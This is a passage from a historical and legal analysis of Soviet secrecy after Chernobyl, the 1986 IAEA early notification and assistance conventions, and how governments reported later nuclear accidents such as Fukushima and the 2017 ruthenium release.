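Soviet leaders had received a franker account seven weeks before the Vienna meeting. On 3 July Shcherbina presented his commission's findings to the Politburo, and long extracts appear in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). He too put the operators' mistakes first, but he also said that the rods could strengthen the reaction as they entered the core, and that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". His experts had warned that an international inspection would lead to the reactor being "ostracized". He blamed the reactor's designers and two ministries as well as the plant. He also reported 104 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl in five years.

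The discussion that followed was unusually quarrelsome. Bryukhanov, who had been dismissed as the plant's director, said that he had thought the emergency button very reliable and had never known why there was a minimum of 15 rods. He had not heard about the Leningrad accident either. Alexander Meshkov, a deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, insisted that the reactor was safe if staff followed the rules. "You surprise me," Gorbachev replied, and accused Meshkov of trying to conceal obvious facts. Legasov said that specialists had known of the reactor's weak spot for 15 years, and accepted part of the blame himself.

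Gorbachev also brought up Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, who had used a 1979 article in the party journal *Kommunist* to question building nuclear plants near cities. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) records Gorbachev saying that "they gagged" Dollezhal afterwards. Gorbachev did not dwell on the party leadership's approval of the sites.

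Little of this reached the public. On 19 July the Politburo announced that the reactor had exploded during badly prepared and poorly supervised experiments, as Smale (1986) reported for the Associated Press. Officials had already listed what to keep secret about the accident in the *Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident* (1986), dated 8 July and now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The first item is information revealing the accident's "true causes".

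Steinberg describes the Politburo's findings as fairly objective and says they stressed the designers' errors. The published extracts support the first point better than the second, because Shcherbina, like the delegation in Vienna, ranked the operators' mistakes above the design flaws. But the foreign experts did not hear how bad the government's own commission thought the reactor was. Steinberg suspects that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation, but has no document to prove it.

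### How the first account came apart

The Soviet report did not mention the rod fault in its section on causes, but it described a fix in a section on improvements. There, Abagyan and colleagues explained that all rods would in future stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core, which would stop the reaction in the lower part of the core from strengthening as the rods moved down. A specialist who already knew about the fault could have recognised it from this passage.

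Analysts abroad put the data the Soviet experts had shared in Vienna into their own computer models. Some could not reproduce so violent a surge from steam alone, so they looked for an additional cause and proposed that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged this effect at another IAEA conference, in 1987. Their openness in Vienna had therefore helped others correct the Soviet conclusions, which may be more than they intended.

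The full correction had to come from inside the Soviet Union. In February 1990 the state nuclear regulator set up Steinberg's commission. The two institutes behind the reactor refused to hand over the recorded data, but the Supreme Court let the commission copy the evidence from the criminal investigation. The commission concluded that the reactor had not met the Soviet Union's own safety rules when it was built. INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges against the operators in November 1992, almost a year after the Soviet Union dissolved.

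| Charge against the staff in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Kept too few control rods in the core | A real violation, but staff did not know why it was so dangerous |
| Let power fall far below the test plan | The cause of the fall is unknown. Going ahead at 200 megawatts departed from the plan |
| Ran all eight cooling pumps | No rule forbade it, though the flow through some pumps was too high |
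| Blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedure required this at low power. The shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Blocked the shutdown linked to water level | Did not happen |
| Switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |

One correction is particularly damaging to the Vienna account. INSAG-1, relying on what Soviet experts said in the week after the meeting, said the operators had broken a ban on running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts. No such ban existed at the time of the accident. Shcherbina had told the Politburo on 3 July that a 700-megawatt limit was "now" in force, so at least some officials knew it was new.

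INSAG still thought the operators had shown very poor judgement, above all in changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. By then, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, had served three years of a ten-year prison sentence. He complained in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 still relied on a mistaken assumption about the cooling water that he had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

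The new findings have become the standard view among specialists. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account updated in April 2026, puts the flawed design first among the causes and the inadequately trained staff second. Steinberg thinks the wider public mostly remembers the 1986 version, because newspapers took little interest in the revision.

### Maps, doses and contaminated food

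The government was far more secretive about health and contamination, especially towards its own citizens. The list of 8 July also covered the amount and make-up of the material released. According to Promote Ukraine's *Secret KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster made public*, the directive extended to radiation levels and rates of illness. In October 1987 a French newspaper correspondent tried to take soil and water samples from Pripyat out of the country, and the KGB reported secretly replacing them with clean ones.

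On 8 May 1986 the Soviet health ministry raised the public's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Governments often accept higher limits in an emergency, but here people did not know that the limits had changed, so they could not judge the risk. Yaroshinskaya, writing for the National Security Archive, argues that the new limits explain why hospitals suddenly began to discharge thousands of patients. That is possible, but the number of people in hospital was still rising four days after the change.

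The treatment of food is better documented. In August 1986, days before the Vienna meeting, the Operational Group noted that about 10,000 tons of contaminated meat were in cold storage and that 30,000 more would follow. Its papers recommended spreading the meat as widely as possible across the country and mixing it with ten times as much clean meat in sausages and tinned food. Dilution reduces each person's dose but exposes many more people, in this case without their consent.

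Foreign experts in Vienna had received estimates of radiation doses and future cancers across the European part of the Soviet Union. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev that it made no sense for people abroad to know more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens did. His letter, published by the National Security Archive, protested the obstruction of *The Chernobyl Notebook*, an account by the nuclear engineer Grigory Medvedev.

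The secrecy gave way in 1989. Early that year Soviet newspapers printed maps showing badly contaminated districts in Belarus and Russia some 200 kilometres from the plant, where many families had stayed for three years without knowing. A Moscow literary journal published Medvedev's book, and deputies in a new parliament, chosen in partly competitive elections, began to demand documents. In 1990, at the government's request, international experts began assessing the health and environmental effects, as PreventionWeb's *The International Chernobyl Project* describes. But when Yaroshinskaya, by then a deputy, tried to copy the Operational Group's minutes in December 1991, officials told her to ask permission from the Communist Party, which had classified them and which the Russian president had already banned. She copied them on a newspaper's photocopier instead.

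### Did Chernobyl cause glasnost?

Glasnost began before Chernobyl, although Gorbachev later gave the accident much of the credit for Soviet openness. Twenty years after the accident, he wrote that it "more than anything else, opened the possibility of much greater freedom of expression". But he had called for glasnost in a speech in December 1984, before he took power, and again at the party congress that ended seven weeks before the explosion. He mainly wanted the press to expose lazy and corrupt officials then, and it had begun to do so. In March 1986 a Kyiv weekly, *Literaturna Ukraina*, published an article by Lyubov Kovalevska about defective materials and poor work at the Chernobyl site.

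At the time of the accident, censors still kept most accidents and all serious discussion of radiation out of print. This changed after April 1986, but unevenly. Gubarev, the *Pravda* editor who had complained to the Central Committee, published a bitter play about the accident that September. When the liner *Admiral Nakhimov* sank in the Black Sea at the end of August, killing more than 400 people, the press reported it within days. But when sick clean-up workers wrote to *Pravda* in October 1986 about their lack of medical care and warm clothing, the editor passed the letter to the Politburo. The Central Committee called their treatment "unacceptably heartless" and ordered officials to put it right, but not publicly. *Pravda* did not print extracts from Legasov's memoirs until May 1988, three weeks after his suicide, and the government did not admit until 1989 that there had been a major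 nuclear accident in the Urals in 1957.

Historians who say Chernobyl hastened the end of the Soviet Union have a stronger case than those who say it caused it. In his 2018 history of the accident, Serhii Plokhy argues that it hastened the collapse largely because anger about the environment gave people a reason to organise outside the party. An early CIA assessment had expected antinuclear opinion to have little effect. But by the end of 1987 Ukrainian writers and scientists had founded an environmental association, Green World, and some of its members later helped to build the national movement, Rukh. In September 1988 thousands of Lithuanians formed a human chain around the Ignalina plant, and in 1989 the Belarusian Popular Front began its Chernobyl marches in Minsk.

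It is less clear how much these movements were about reactors. In *Eco-Nationalism* (1996), the political scientist Jane Dawson found that opposition to nuclear power often stood in for a demand for independence from Moscow, which was still dangerous to make openly. Lithuania is her best example, since enthusiasm for closing Ignalina faded once the plant belonged to an independent state that needed the electricity. The argument fits Belarus less well, because large areas there were badly contaminated and people had an immediate reason to want the maps.

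Others doubt that there was much openness. The exiled dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, quoted in the Bukovsky Archive's *Secret Chernobyl (1986-2019)*, mocked Western commentators for giving Gorbachev the benefit of the doubt and insisted that the party could never have promoted a genuine liberal. His scepticism fits 1986 much better than 1989, when Soviet newspapers were printing things that would once have sent their authors to prison. But it is a useful caution about Gorbachev's own account, which presents an episode of concealment as the beginning of reform.

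The timing suggests that Chernobyl contributed less to glasnost than glasnost did to disclosure about the accident. The most important disclosures came three years after the accident, when censorship was weakening on every subject and candidates had to compete for votes. Chernobyl did lead people to ask about their own children's health, and the government's refusal to answer was very hard to defend.

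## What do the 1986 conventions require, and what did states refuse?

The two conventions of September 1986 oblige a government to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that could harm them, and set terms on which governments may ask for and give help, but they do not oblige anyone to help. The duty to warn is binding but has a large gap, because the government that has the accident is the first to decide whether it could affect other countries. Several states tried to narrow that gap during the negotiations and failed.

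### From advice to obligation

The drafters could build on two sets of advisory guidelines that the IAEA had published after Three Mile Island. One covered emergency assistance, and the other, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), covered notification. Experts and observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, had worked on the notification guidelines in May 1984.

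The notification guidelines advised neighbouring states to agree in advance on what they would report. Their general definition made an event reportable if radioactive material might cross a border and could be significant for safety. They also offered a narrower, practical rule that a government should warn a neighbour "forthwith" if it had alerted the authorities around a plant and the plant's emergency planning zone extended across the border. These zones, where officials prepare to protect people, usually reach some tens of kilometres. In 1986 the nearest foreign country was more than 400 kilometres from Chernobyl, so the practical rule did not call for Moscow to warn anyone.

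Another recommendation, which the conventions left out, was that a state that received a warning should not normally protect its people earlier, or more strictly, than the state where the accident happened. This looks unwise after Chernobyl, because if Poland had followed it, Polish children would have had to wait for iodine until Moscow gave it to Soviet children.

In May 1986 the IAEA's governing board called for two treaties. Experts from 62 states negotiated them in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch ambassador, L. H. J. B. van Gorkom. They worked from drafts that the IAEA's staff had based on the guidelines, and approved both texts by consensus. The IAEA's General Conference, where every member state has a seat, adopted the conventions at a special session on 26 September. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*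 (1986) contains the texts the experts approved, several of the proposals that failed, and a summary of what the experts said at the end of the meeting.

In a speech to that session, printed in the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Blix said governments were now accepting "important obligations" to report accidents immediately. The IAEA's safety standards for reactors were still only advice, he said, although they were influential and some countries had written them into law. He wanted governments to consider making a few basic rules mandatory, but expected this to be difficult because reactors and their sites differ so much. States were therefore willing to bind themselves to report accidents before they would bind themselves to specific measures to prevent them.

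### What a government must report

The adopted text of the Early Notification Convention is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Under Article 1, the duty to warn arises when three conditions hold:

- The accident involves a facility or activity on the convention's list.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The material has crossed a border or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

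The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, radioactive waste, the transport of nuclear fuel, radioactive sources for medicine, farming and industry, and nuclear power supplies in spacecraft. It covers reactors in submarines and reactors that make plutonium for bombs, but not nuclear weapons themselves. The Swiss expert noted that no earlier multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities.

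Under Article 2, the government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected that an accident has happened, what kind it is, and when and where it occurred. It must then "promptly" send them whatever information it has that could help them limit the harm. Article 2 sets no deadline in hours for either step.

Article 5 lists the information for the second step: the facility and the cause; how the accident is likely to develop; the quantity, composition and height of the release; weather and water conditions; radiation measurements; and any measures to protect people outside the plant. A government only has to send what it has at the time, but it must add to this as it learns more, so it can't delay because it doesn't know the cause. By the afternoon of 27 April 1986, the Soviet government could have supplied much of this information, including the evacuation of Pripyat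 and Izrael's forecast that the contamination would spread abroad.

Every party must also name an office that other governments can reach at any hour. The IAEA must keep one too, and pass on any warning it receives. These modest provisions fill one of the gaps in the old principle of good neighbourliness, which didn't specify whom officials should contact.

A government that receives information may use it freely unless the sender supplied it in confidence. Argentina's expert complained that this clause had begun as a promise to use the information in good faith, to protect health and not for political or commercial advantage, and had become a rule about secrecy. A government can therefore meet its obligations while its own citizens and its neighbours' learn very little. The convention would have allowed the arrangement Blix made in Moscow in May 1986, under which national authorities received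 daily radiation readings but the public did not.

The experts also dropped an article that would have required affected states to send their contamination measurements to the IAEA, which could then pass them on to other states in the path of the cloud. Some experts had objected that two sets of information about one accident might overlap. The American expert welcomed a text that required only one state to report, because reports from several might cause confusion in a crisis and the state where the accident happened would know most about it. That state usually does know most, but in April 1986 the Soviet Union was silent, and the world learned of the accident from instruments in Scandinavia. The convention does not require a country that finds unexplained fallout on its territory to tell anyone.

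If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must first consult each other. If that does not settle the dispute within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. Article 11 lets a state opt out of arbitration and the court when it joins. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all opted out when they signed, as did most of Moscow's allies. Britain was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that did not opt out when it signed.

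The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October 1986, a month after Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway signed without needing further approval at home. Twelve other signatories, including the Soviet Union, China, Britain and West Germany, promised to apply it provisionally until they completed their own procedures. The Assistance Convention took effect in February 1987.

### The argument over weapons

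The Swiss expert described the treatment of nuclear weapons as the "key political problem" of the four weeks of negotiations. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed requiring governments to report any nuclear accident that could matter to another state, whatever its source. Iran also proposed a text that expressly included "nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests". Iran's expert blamed the failure of these efforts on two governments he did not name, though one was plainly the United States.

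The American expert gave two reasons. The first was that the treaty should concentrate on the facilities that posed the greatest risk to the public, which were reactors and fuel plants, whether civilian or military. In the American view, accidents with weapons and radiation from weapons tests were not hazardous enough to need such detailed rules. The second reason was national security. Until the day before the final meeting, he was under instructions to oppose even an indirect mention of weapons.

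India's expert answered both points. The expert argued that if safety precautions made weapons accidents as unlikely as the nuclear powers said, those powers would have almost nothing to report and could lose nothing by promising to report it. The expert also said that no one wanted military secrets, only word that an accident had happened. The first argument is good, but the second is less convincing because a notice has to give the place and nature of the accident, and a government may keep the location of its weapons secret even from its allies.

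The way out came from a formula close to one that Spain had proposed. Article 3 provides that states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. Governments had always been free to do that, so the article's main use was to give the nuclear powers something to attach promises to. Van Gorkom appealed to them to make such promises, and they did, in varying terms:

- The United States would voluntarily report every accident that had, or might have, effects across borders. Energy Secretary John Herrington repeated this at the special session in September.
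- The Soviet Union was prepared to report accidents with weapons or nuclear explosions if the effects abroad might be significant. In September Shcherbina extended this to all nuclear accidents that might send radioactive material across a border.
- Britain intended to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and in September also promised to report accidents at its military installations.
- China was prepared to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and its expert undertook to recommend a formal declaration.
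- France had wanted the treaty to cover all accidents, but held that a state could withhold information if its national security might be at risk.

Ireland's expert understood all five nuclear-weapon states to be willing to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Sweden's expert mentioned only the four other than France, which seems the more accurate reading of what France had said that day. Japan hoped that governments would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation, but the word "may" in the article does not support that. The promises are statements of policy, which a later government can change, and the French exception could cover most accidents with a weapon.

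### Who decides that an accident is serious?

A second dispute drew less attention but is more directly relevant to Chernobyl. Even the broad texts proposed by the seven states and by Iran would have let a government judge for itself whether its accident could matter to other countries. Italy, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands wanted the duty to notify to depend on something outsiders could observe.

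Italy had first proposed that governments report every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. When that failed, it joined Austria and Switzerland in proposing a compromise text, under which a government would also have to give warning once it had taken emergency measures to protect its own people. The Swiss expert argued that other countries needed time to prepare because the wind might change, and that an early warning would also help the state with the accident by preventing rumours that could damage its trade and tourism. The Dutch expert similarly argued that a country should report any accident serious enough, under its own rules, to trigger a large emergency response outside the plant.

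Applied to what Moscow knew on the afternoon of Sunday 27 April 1986, the versions give different results:

| Version | When a government must give warning | Chernobyl, Sunday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Practical rule in the 1985 guidelines | The plant's emergency planning zone crosses the border | No duty |
| Article 1 as adopted | The release may cross a border and could be significant for another state's safety | Probably a duty, but open to dispute |
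| Seven-state text and Iran's text | Much the same test, for any kind of accident | Probably a duty, but open to dispute |
| Austria, Italy and Switzerland | The state has taken emergency measures to protect its population, or the release may cross a border | A clear duty, because buses were emptying Pripyat |
| The Netherlands | National rules call for an extensive response outside the plant | A clear duty |

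Opponents of the Italian, Austrian and Swiss text argued that it went beyond what the IAEA's board had asked for. Italy's expert replied that the board had spoken only of accidents "with possible transboundary effects" and had not required those effects to be significant. The adopted treaty is narrower on that point than the board's request. Italy would not join the consensus on Article 1, though it signed the convention in September. The Dutch accepted the adopted wording because they thought it implied what they had wanted it to state. Australia recorded its view that governments should presume a duty to report in doubtful cases. A court may consult such statements if a treaty's wording is unclear, but four of the five nuclear powers had made sure that no court could hear a case against them without their consent.

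The wording is unclear. Canada and Portugal joined the critics in pointing out that nobody had defined "radiological safety significance", and the Swiss expert asked the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define it. Blix told the special session that after Chernobyl, Britain and Sweden had declared milk unfit to drink at 2,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of iodine-131 a litre, Poland at 1,000, Austria at 370 and the West German state of Hesse at 20. The same cloud could therefore count as significant in Hesse but not in Britain, and the convention does not specify whose standard applies.

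### Could the Soviet Union lawfully have stayed silent?

Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer who contributed to the collection from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency, reads Article 1 of the early notification convention as letting the state that has the accident decide whether radioactive material has escaped and whether it could affect safety in another state. The duty to warn arises only if that state answers yes to both. The Soviet Union maintained in 1986 that the release did no harm abroad. Pelzer concludes that, had the convention been in force, Moscow would probably not have reported the accident and would have been within its rights. The convention therefore creates obligations "for the willing only", and those states would probably have warned others anyway.

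Pelzer's prediction is more persuasive than the legal conclusion. Article 1 does not expressly give the decision to anyone. Its threshold is low, since it applies if a release "may" cross a border and "could" be significant. International law also requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith. On that basis, the answer changes from day to day.

On Saturday morning, officials in Moscow had been told that the reactor was intact. A government that believed this could honestly have decided that it had nothing to report.

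By Sunday afternoon, the Soviet government knew that the reactor had been destroyed, was evacuating Pripyat, and had Izrael's forecast. It would have found it hard to claim in good faith that the release *could not* matter to anyone abroad. A Soviet lawyer could still have argued that detectable radiation is not always dangerous, which would have been hard to refute without an agreed definition. On Tuesday the government told foreign capitals that the spreading radiation exceeded permitted levels, and from then on silence would have been a breach on almost any reading.

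In practice, none of this would have put much pressure on Moscow. Nobody abroad could have shown what the leadership knew on Sunday, because the papers that prove it stayed secret for years. A state that suspected a breach would have had to consult for up to a year, and could not then have forced the dispute into arbitration or the court, because the Soviet Union accepted neither. So Pelzer is right about the result, even if the law was less favourable to Moscow than he suggests.

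The convention might still have made some difference on Sunday if Moscow stayed silent because nobody had considered a warning. With a standing duty to call the IAEA and an office in Moscow responsible for doing so, someone would at least have had to raise the matter. It is unclear whether an official would have dared to call before the Politburo met. Shcherbina, whose commission had told Moscow the truth that Sunday morning, signed the convention for the Soviet Union in September.

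### Help, but no duty to give it

The Assistance Convention is broader because it covers any nuclear accident or radiological emergency, regardless of its significance. A state that needs help may ask for it even if the accident happened elsewhere. It may ask other states directly or through the IAEA, and should specify what it needs. A state that receives a request is only required to decide promptly whether it can help, and on what terms, and to reply.

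The IAEA staff's first draft had required more. A state that received a request was to "use its best endeavours" to provide the help promptly, within the limits of its capability. When the negotiations opened on 21 July, Blix told the experts that this would not leave the matter purely to a government's discretion. He called it "a bona fide obligation", but one that "does not go very far". The experts still found it too demanding and removed it. Pelzer notes that states can ask for help, and accept or refuse, without a treaty.

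The rest of the convention deals with concerns that might make a willing government hesitate. In the text the experts approved, the state receiving help directs the work on its territory, protects the foreign staff and their equipment, and exempts the staff from arrest and taxes. It repays the costs unless the helper waives them, and helpers should take account of the needs of developing countries. Except where the individuals concerned acted with wilful misconduct, the receiving state may not sue the helpers for damage they cause, must deal with claims from others, and must compensate the helpers for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. States may opt out of the rules on immunity and on claims.

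These terms favour the helper, and some experts thought them unfair. Argentina's expert compared the text to a commercial service contract, under which a country already suffering from an accident would also pay for any harm its rescuers did. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but lay close to a very large French nuclear plant, raised a harder case, in which a state causes an accident, sends help to the neighbour it contaminated, and then bills that neighbour for the help. Its expert thought Luxembourg very unlikely to sign. The objection is sound, and it arose because the negotiators had left payment for the damage to separate liability rules.

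There is still a practical argument for generous terms. Sweden's expert pointed out that time can be critical in saving lives, and that rules settled in advance let staff and equipment cross borders quickly. The American expert said that Washington would find it easier to offer help to states that accepted the articles on immunity and claims in full. The convention makes help easier to give but no more certain. It does not require any state to ask for help, so it would not have changed the Soviet Union's decision to tell Western governments on 30 April that it needed none.

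### Is a weak treaty better than none?

Legal scholars criticised both conventions for these gaps, and Pelzer accepts most of the criticism. But Pelzer argues that the conventions were the best that states could achieve, because negotiations tend to produce vaguer results when more governments take part, and this one included both sides of the Cold War and dealt with matters that both considered sensitive. The record of the final meeting supports this argument on weapons, where the United States changed its position only at the last moment. It offers weaker support on the trigger for a warning, because the recorded objection was about the experts' mandate, which the IAEA's board could have changed if its members had wanted to.

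Pelzer also argues that the conventions improved on what existed before. In April 1986 a government seeking information from Moscow could appeal only to general principles, or to an air pollution treaty that might not apply. After October it could point to a written duty to provide a listed set of data. This helps states that want to comply and need to know how, and it makes silence harder to justify afterwards.

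The notification convention required more change from some states than from others. Herrington told the special session that it would require no change in American policy, so by that account the agreement was shallow for the United States. It was a larger step for the Soviet Union, at least on paper, because the government had kept even the existence of earlier accidents secret. But Gorbachev had called for an international early warning system in his address of 14 May, before the negotiations began, so the treaty may mostly have recorded a policy change that was already under way.

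Some 60 states had signed the conventions by the time Blix reported to the UN General Assembly that autumn. By November 2005, 97 states had joined the notification convention and 94 had joined the assistance convention, according to Pelzer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations: Euratom, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization.

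Pelzer's last point in defence of the conventions is that both invite states to make more detailed agreements with one another, and he reports that a very large number have done so. He sees this as an early form of the incentive convention, which relies more on reporting and shared interest than on penalties. Sweden's expert had expected neighbours to settle the details this way, by setting exact radiation levels for a warning, exchanging information about faults in their plants and training their emergency staff together. Austria was already negotiating such agreements with all its neighbours. A bilateral agreement can supply the clear trigger that Article 1 lacks, but only if both governments want one. Neighbours who already trust each other are therefore more likely to make one than neighbours where one government has reason to fear that the other will not report an accident.

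## Have governments given notice of later accidents?

Governments now routinely report minor nuclear events to the IAEA. But there appears to be no public record of any government formally invoking the mandatory duty in the Early Notification Convention. Japan gave notice of the Fukushima disaster in 2011 under the convention's voluntary clause. When a radioactive cloud crossed Europe in 2017, no government admitted causing it, and most of the evidence came from instruments in other countries.

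### The machinery in Vienna

The IAEA's round-the-clock warning office has operated as the Incident and Emergency Centre since 2005. According to the IAEA web page *Incident and Emergency Centre*, the agency set up the centre because the use of nuclear technology was growing and so was concern about malicious use of radioactive material. The centre handles emergencies caused by accidents, negligence or deliberate acts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA note that some earlier events had fallen outside the strict scope of the 1986 conventions, and that practical arrangements developed alongside the treaties to deal with them.

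To issue a warning, a national contact point, usually the nuclear regulator, sends the centre a standard message. Staff there check that the message came from the right office and that its meaning is clear, then post it on a restricted website, now called the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), and alert the other contact points. The IAEA (2011), in the report on its response to Fukushima, calls these checks authentication and verification, but neither establishes whether the message is true.

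The IAEA tests the system through Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, which range from simple communication checks to full simulations of an accident. It holds a full simulation every three to five years, and the one in 2017 drew 83 states and 11 international organisations. In the most recent, in June 2025, officials spent 36 hours responding to an imaginary severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

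Everyday readiness is much weaker. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* reports that only 42 percent of emergency contact points confirmed test messages in 2024, down from 51 percent a year earlier. A contact point that doesn't confirm a test may still answer a real warning, but the system depends on someone reading the message, even at night or on a holiday.

The Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of experts and equipment that governments could send abroad, has similar gaps. The Assistance Convention obliges its parties to tell the IAEA what they could offer, within the limits of their capabilities. By the end of 2024, 43 of the 129 parties had registered anything, though some of the others may have little to offer.

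### Europe's alerts and the severity scale

In December 1987 the European Community set up an alert system called the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE). A member state must alert the European Commission, and any other members that may be affected, once it decides on widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency. The duty covers accidents at home and dangerous radioactivity that the state detects from elsewhere. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had failed to get a similar trigger into the 1986 convention, but the Community's twelve members, which already shared a customs union and a court, evidently found it easier to accept.

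An early warning can be embarrassing when the event turns out to be small. In June 2008 cooling water leaked inside Slovenia's Krško nuclear plant. The Slovenian regulator sent an ECURIE alert, which the Commission passed on to every member state and the public. No radioactive material escaped, but Austria complained because Slovenia had also sent its neighbours a form that described the event as an exercise. The alert made headlines across Europe, which may have made other regulators more careful with the form but also more hesitant to send it.

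The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to prevent such confusion by giving the public a simple measure of severity. The IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only events rated at level 7. Each country rates its own events, so the scale has the same weakness as the duty to warn.

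### Tokaimura, 1999

On 30 September 1999, workers at a uranium fuel plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Radiation alarms sounded at 10.35 a.m., and the company told the Japanese government about 45 minutes later. The reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two workers later died. Officials evacuated about 160 people living nearby and told around 310,000 to stay indoors.

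The IAEA appears to have learned of the accident from news reports and then asked Japan for official information. Japan rated the accident level 4. Little radioactive material had left the plant and the accident posed no danger to other countries, so the mandatory duty to give notice did not apply. Under the text that Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed in 1986, Japan would have had to give warning as soon as it took emergency measures to protect its people.

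### Fukushima, 2011

The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The IAEA's own earthquake specialists raised the alarm in Vienna, and its staff contacted the Japanese regulator. The IAEA later published its log, which gives times in UTC, nine hours behind Japan. The table combines this log with events in Japan.

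| Time (UTC) | In Japan | At the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 05:46 | Earthquake | |
| 06:42 | Plant operator tells officials that the reactors have lost power | Earthquake specialist alerts the emergency centre |
| 07:21 | | Centre reaches the Japanese regulator |
| 07:45 | Operator reports that it cannot inject emergency cooling water | |
| 08:45 | | First formal message from the regulator logged, naming only the Onagawa plant |
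| 09:45 | | Second message names Fukushima Daiichi |
| 12 March, 06:36 | Explosion at Unit 1 | |
| 09:43 | | Centre sends governments information on the explosion |
| 14 March, 02:01 | Explosion at Unit 3 | |
| 02:45 | | Centre confirms the explosion to governments |

Japan's first formal message about Fukushima Daiichi reached Vienna about three hours after the operator had reported the loss of power. That was slow compared with a telephone call but very fast compared with Chernobyl, and the message arrived before most of the radioactive release. Japan's delay in passing on news of explosions fell from about three hours to 44 minutes. By early June, it had sent more than 950 messages.

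The IAEA records in a footnote that Japan supplied its information about Fukushima under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, the voluntary clause. Instruments across the northern hemisphere were detecting material from the plant, but Japan could reasonably argue that the doses abroad were too small to matter. Japan did not invoke the Assistance Convention either, but it asked the IAEA for radiation experts on 15 March, and the next day the IAEA passed a Japanese request for robots and remote-controlled vehicles to the United States and France. The IAEA's emergency centre works the same way whether or not a government invokes the treaties.

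If Japan had stopped sending messages in the second week, it would therefore have been hard to accuse the country of breaking the convention. South Korea faced this problem in April, when the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea and the South Korean government complained that nobody had warned it beforehand.

The bigger difficulty was that Japan did not know how bad the accident was. It first rated the accident level 4, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April, about four weeks after the largest releases. On 16 March, when Japan was evacuating only the area within 20 kilometres of the plant, the American nuclear regulator advised US citizens within 80 kilometres to leave, partly because it mistakenly believed that a pool of used fuel had lost its water. Governments later gave the IAEA a larger role. According to a summary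 of nuclear safety law by the IAEA (2022), the agency may now analyse the available information and forecast how an accident could develop, rather than mainly pass on what the affected state has confirmed.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

In early October 2017, laboratories in several European countries found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel, in their air filters. A reactor accident was unlikely because it would have released many radioactive substances together, and the filters held almost no others. The laboratories compared results through an informal network called the Ring of Five. The IAEA asked European governments for their measurements and for any event that might explain them, and none reported an accident.

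Olivier Masson of the French radiation protection institute and dozens of colleagues across Europe published the most complete reconstruction in 2019. They traced the cloud to the southern Urals and dated the release to 25 or 26 September. They thought the most likely source was Mayak, the Russian complex that reprocesses used nuclear fuel and the site of the 1957 accident. They estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, a very large amount of ruthenium, though the concentrations that reached Europe were harmless.

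The Russian nuclear corporation, Rosatom, denied that an accident had occurred at Mayak. In November the Russian weather service published measurements showing unusually high ruthenium levels near Mayak in late September. A Russian commission then suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere, although the IAEA had found no sign of this. Russia has never accepted responsibility.

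Whether Russia broke the Early Notification Convention is uncertain even if Masson and colleagues are right. The material clearly crossed borders, but the doses in Europe were far too low for people to need protection. But on the day of the release, nobody could have been sure where the wind would carry the material or how much of it would fall with the rain. The convention applies to releases that *could* be significant, so a cautious government would have given warning.

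### The Nyonoksa explosion, 2019

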